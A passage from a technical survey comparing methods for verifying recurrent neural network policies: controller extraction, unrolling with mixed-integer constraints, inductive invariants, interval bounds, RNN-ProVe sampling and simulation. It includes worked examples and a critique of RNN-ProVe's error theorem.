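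With 100 nodes, whether the check is possible depends on the kind of update. A deterministic update needs 2.4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, while a random one needs 240 GB. The Gumbel-softmax method produces random updates, and its softmax gives every next node a nonzero probability. Keeping only the three most probable next nodes in each case, and rescaling their probabilities, would reduce the chain to 450 million transitions, which would need 7.2 GB and take 75 minutes to solve. This produces a new controller, which the user has to both check and deploy.

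A large controller is also hard to fill in from recordings. In the format of Carr and colleagues, the table has 30,000 cells for three nodes and a million for 100, so a recording of a million steps would average 33 steps per cell with three nodes but only one with 100. With 100 nodes, the user therefore needs a method that computes the entries from the network.

Small controllers save even more time when the policy needs several rounds of repair. If each of the nine rounds after the first needs only 400 training iterations (2.3 minutes) and 5 minutes for extraction, all ten rounds with random updates take just under two hours for three nodes and almost six hours for ten. Solving the chain takes over 70 per cent of the ten-node total, so after the first round, reducing the number of transitions saves more time than speeding up training.

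## Checking the network without extracting a controller

The resulting proof is about the extracted controller. A user who has to certify the network itself, for example because it is already in service, can check it directly. Most direct methods treat every outcome with a positive probability as merely possible, so they can prove that a bad event never happens but can't compute how likely it is.

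In the corridor, a worst-case check gives the same verdict for the original network, which succeeds with probability 0.81, and the altered one, which succeeds with probability 0.162, because a crash is possible with both. When a network samples its actions from a softmax layer, every action has a positive probability, so a worst-case check would have to allow for every action at every step. These methods therefore suit networks that always take the highest-scoring action.

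### Unrolling over a fixed horizon

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, checked a network together with its environment over a fixed number of steps $k$. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Unroll the network, so that ordinary connections between copies replace its memory.
2. Write the copies, the observations and the environment's transitions as linear constraints, some of which contain yes-or-no variables.
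3. Add a constraint stating that the requirement fails.
4. Ask a solver whether any permitted starting state satisfies all the constraints.

A solution describes a run in which the network fails, and if there is none, the requirement holds for every starting state in the set. The procedure is sound and complete for the chosen horizon, so given enough time it always gives the correct answer.

The yes-or-no variables come from the activation function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0,x)$. A solver for linear constraints can handle $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in the form

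$$y \geq x,\quad y \geq 0,\quad y \leq x + M(1-\delta),\quad y \leq M\delta,\quad \delta \in \{0,1\},$$

where $M$ is larger than any value that $x$ can take in either direction. Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $y = x$, and $\delta = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Every unit needs its own $\delta$ at every step, so even a single copy per step of a 16-unit network gives $2^{128}$ combinations over eight steps. Solvers rule out most of them without trying them, but the worst case is exponential.

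The method assumes ReLU units and a deterministic, piecewise-linear environment. Akintunde and colleagues tested it on a pendulum that a 16-unit network had to keep upright. Since a pendulum's motion isn't linear, they trained a second ReLU network to approximate it. The proof covers this approximation and extends to the real pendulum only if someone also bounds the approximation error. Their solver found a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes it the same way three times without correcting the fall.

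*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) measures how quickly verification time grows with the number of steps. The test checked the tilt of a simulated lunar lander controlled by two recurrent layers of 32 units. Unrolling took about 23 seconds for one step and at least 7,900 for five, and it exceeded the 10,000-second limit at six. Part of the computation is avoidable. Akintunde and colleagues encode the whole history again for every action, so six steps need 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 copies of the recurrent layer. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) reuses the hidden state from the previous step, so each step adds only one copy.

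With this encoding, checking ten steps of the lander took between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds. Hosseini and colleagues reduced this to between 396 and 553 seconds by first computing rough bounds on each unit, which settle some of the yes-or-no variables in advance. Their version also allows several possible next states, such as those caused by wind. Ten steps is still short compared with the roughly 600 steps in Hudák and colleagues' simulations.

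For a finite POMDP, one can track probabilities over a short horizon by listing every pair of model state and exact hidden state reachable at each step, together with its probability. After $k$ steps, the probability of having reached the goal is a lower bound on the network's value, and 1 minus the probability of having crashed is an upper bound. In the altered corridor, every run ends within four steps, so both bounds then equal 0.162. This calculation certifies the network itself, and it works with any activation function and with random actions. The obstacle is the number of histories, which doubles with every round of listening in the tiger network.

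### Invariants over the hidden states

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start of a run and, whenever it holds at one step, also holds at the next. It therefore holds throughout the run, and checking it requires only one step of the network. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants that bound each memory unit by a multiple of the time elapsed.

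Their running example has a single unit, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with $h_0 = 0$ and inputs between −3 and 3. The output must stay below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the memory entering step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$. This holds at $t = 1$, where the memory is 0. If it holds at step $t$, the new memory is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the bound for the next step. The output at the fifth step is therefore at most 12 + 3 = 15, below the limit of 16.

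The program finds the factor 3 itself by repeated halving. It loosens a proposed bound if the bound is not an invariant, and tightens it if it is an invariant but doesn't imply the requirement. The search is harder with several memory units, because loosening the bound on one can invalidate the bound on another.

Avoiding the copies saves a lot of time. On one small network, Jacoby and colleagues proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. On larger speaker-recognition networks, they tried to prove that small changes to a recording could not make the network score the runner-up above the correct speaker, and they succeeded in 1,919 of 2,850 cases. The other 931 were inconclusive because either the network was vulnerable or the invariant was too weak. The success rate fell with longer recordings because the bounds keep growing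 with time, whereas the actual values usually level off.

These networks had at most eight memory units per layer and did not interact with an environment. If the method were applied to a policy, it would have to allow every sequence of observations within the given ranges, including sequences the environment could never produce. Hosseini and Lomuscio include the environment when checking requirements of the form "always safe". They compute every action the network could take while the system is safe, then check that none of these actions leads out of the safe region. This can raise false alarms, because an action may be dangerous only in a state where the network never chooses it.

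Hosseini and colleagues reduce such false alarms by looking for an invariant over environment states and hidden states jointly. In one version of the search, they start from the initial set and keep adding successors until nothing new appears. They proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, taking at most 12 seconds for each angle limit. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the search timed out at 10,000 seconds for two of the four angle limits. Both networks have 32 recurrent units, so size alone doesn't predict how long verification takes. Verification over an unbounded time horizon is undecidable in general, so some searches for an invariant will never succeed.

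### Interval bounds on reachable hidden states

Interval bounds need the least computation. The method gives each input and hidden unit a lower and an upper limit, propagates these limits through one step of the network, and repeats the calculation with the results. If the final limits satisfy the requirement, so does every run. The method also works for sigmoid and tanh units, but it needs either a range for each input or an environment that the limits can be propagated through as well.

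The bounds become loose because intervals don't record how quantities depend on each other. *DiffRNN* (2020) gives a small example. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $5x - 4x = x$ does too, but subtracting the interval for $4x$ from the interval for $5x$ gives −9 to 9.

In a recurrent network, this error can feed back into the memory. Hosseini and colleagues describe a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the update

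$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

The first inner term never exceeds the second, so $z$ stays at 0. But separately, the first term can be as high as 1 and the second as low as 0. Interval arithmetic combines these extremes, although no input produces both, so its upper limit on $z$ rises to 1, 2 and 3 over the first three steps. On the lunar lander, intervals alone settled every case at one and two steps, one of three cases at three steps, and none beyond three steps.

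*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that replacing fixed limits with formulas in terms of the inputs gives tighter bounds. In the *DiffRNN* example, keeping the formulas $5x$ and $4x$ gives their exact difference, $x$. But even exact limits on each unit can include values that the unit never takes. After two noises, the tiger network's hidden state is about ±0.55 or ±0.88, and the tightest interval containing these values also contains 0.2. If the network would open the wrong door at 0.2, the check can't confirm that the network is safe, even though no history produces that value.

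### RNN-ProVe: sampling plausible hidden states

Marzari and Marchesini developed RNN-ProVe to avoid counting such impossible hidden states. It estimates how often the network would choose a bad action in a given state, across the hidden states with which it could arrive there. It has four steps:

1. During training, record the environment's state together with the network's hidden state at each step.
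2. Train a classifier on these pairs to predict whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given state.
3. For the state of interest, draw hidden states uniformly from the whole range and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the network on each accepted hidden state with the state's observation, and report the share that leads to a bad action.

The method needs access to the true state during training but doesn't need transition probabilities. It also works with GRU units, which the mixed-integer methods can't handle exactly.

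Marzari and Marchesini tested it on grid worlds where a robot must avoid obstacles but sees only the neighbouring cells. They compared it with sampling without the classifier, and with a slower baseline that uses the same classifier but computes the share from linear bounds on the network instead of from samples.

| Grid | Hidden units | RNN-ProVe | Without the classifier | Slower baseline | Baseline's time |
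|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.42% | 23.87% | 1.43% | 216 seconds |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.37% | 21.24% | 13.01% | 1,051 seconds |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 0.79% | 4.94% | no result | over 45 minutes |

Each RNN-ProVe figure comes from a million candidates, and the sampling took about 0.02 seconds. That time can't include training the classifier, which ran for 1,000 epochs.

On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 110,293 of the million candidates, and the violation rate among these was much lower than among all candidates. The close match with the baseline confirms only the sampling, since a mistake in the classifier would affect both results. The 4 × 4 grid is a better test of the classifier, because there Marzari and Marchesini could also run the baseline with exact information about which hidden states are feasible. This gave a violation rate of 1.44 per cent, almost the same as with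 the classifier.

### What the RNN-ProVe guarantee covers

The method comes with a theorem that bounds the error of the estimate. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the margin for direct simulation. The total margin is

$$\epsilon = \hat e + \epsilon_{\text{clf}} + \epsilon_{\text{ver}},$$

where $\hat e$ is the classifier's measured error rate, $\epsilon_{\text{clf}}$ allows for chance in that measurement, and $\epsilon_{\text{ver}}$ allows for chance in the sampling. To keep the sampling error within $\epsilon_{\text{ver}}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta_{\text{ver}}$, one needs

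$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{ver}})}{2\,\epsilon_{\text{ver}}^2}$$

accepted hidden states. The classifier's validation set has to satisfy the same formula with its own two parameters.

Marzari and Marchesini work through an example with a confidence of 99.9 per cent, where the remaining 0.1 per cent is split equally so that each $\delta$ is 0.0005, and both allowances are 0.02. The numerator is then $\ln(2/0.0005) = \ln(4000)$, and $N$ must be at least 10,368. They print $\ln(2000)$, which would give about 9,500, but their stated result of 10,362 is close to the correct one, so the slip has no practical importance.

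A more serious problem is that the theorem and the method concern different quantities. The method estimates the share of accepted hidden states that lead to violations, whereas the theorem concerns the volume of feasible, violating hidden states as a share of the whole range. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 11 per cent of the candidates and 13.37 per cent of those led to violations, so the corresponding share of the whole range is about 1.5 per cent, almost 12 percentage points below the estimate. The stated margin is 1.05 points. Strictly speaking, the theorem's target is 0, because the reachable hidden states form a countable set, which has no volume. Nearly all the accepted hidden states must therefore be neighbours of feasible ones.

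One could restate the theorem for the share among feasible hidden states, counting a state as feasible if it lies within some tolerance of a reachable one. A small classifier error could then cause a large error in the estimate. If the classifier accepts 11 per cent of the range and misjudges 1 per cent of the range, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.01/0.11, or about 9 percentage points.

The classifier's error rate is also hard to interpret. Marzari and Marchesini measure it on held-out collected data but apply the classifier to hidden states drawn uniformly from the whole range. Hoeffding's inequality covers only new data drawn in the same way as the validation data, so an accuracy of 99.99 per cent on the collected data doesn't establish the accuracy on the uniformly drawn states.

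Even an exact violation rate would not give the probability that a run fails, because it weights equal volumes of hidden states equally. Suppose the network errs in 1 per cent of the feasible volume for some state, so the violation rate there is 1 per cent. If 90 per cent of visits to the state have a hidden state in that 1 per cent of the volume, the network errs on 90 per cent of visits. The violation rate can also overstate the risk. If only one run in a thousand reaches a state, a violation rate of 13 per cent there adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall probability of failure.

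The results are still useful for finding weak points. Marzari and Marchesini map the violation rates on the 8 × 8 grid and find that they are much higher at some positions near obstacles than at others, which the average reward doesn't show. Those positions would be good places to start retraining. The method is weaker as a certificate than it looks. On the 16 × 16 grid, the estimate of 0.79 per cent has a stated margin of 2.61 percentage points, so even if that margin is correct, the rate could be as high as 3.4 per cent.

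### Simulation and the choice of method

Plain simulation estimates the probability of failure directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 9,500 independent, complete runs are enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence. Simulation requires neither a classifier nor access to the hidden states, and it works for any architecture. Unlike RNN-ProVe, it weights states and histories by how often they occur. However, it is a poor way to establish that a failure is extremely rare.

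| Method | Object certified | Model needed | Horizon | Type of guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | Network | Environment made of linear pieces | Fixed, about ten steps or fewer in the lander tests | Proof for every possible run, or a counterexample | Solver time, exponential in the worst case |
| Listing all histories | Network | Complete finite POMDP | Fixed and short | Exact probability | Number of histories |
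| Invariants | Network | Input ranges, or an environment made of linear pieces | Long or unlimited | Proof for every possible run, often inconclusive | Finding a tight enough invariant |
| Interval bounds | Network | Input ranges, or an environment with computable bounds | Fixed, very short in practice | Proof for every possible run, often inconclusive | Bounds that loosen at each step |
| RNN-ProVe | Network's choice in a given state | Simulator that reveals the state | One decision | Estimated violation rate, with a flawed error bound | Collecting data and training the classifier |
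| Plain simulation | Network | Simulator or the real system | Length of a run | Failure probability within a margin, at a stated confidence | Number of runs |
| Controller extraction | Controller | Complete finite POMDP | Unlimited | Computed value, exact up to rounding | Training, and a chain that grows with the nodes |

For a requirement such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.8", the user can usually check the network itself either by simulation or by extracting a controller and applying the disagreement test. The second method is worthwhile only if the controller is a close copy of the network. If the requirement is that something must never happen, simulation can find a violation but can't rule one out, so the user needs unrolling for a short task or an invariant for a long one. It makes sense to try interval bounds first because they take very little time and any case they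 settle needs no further work.
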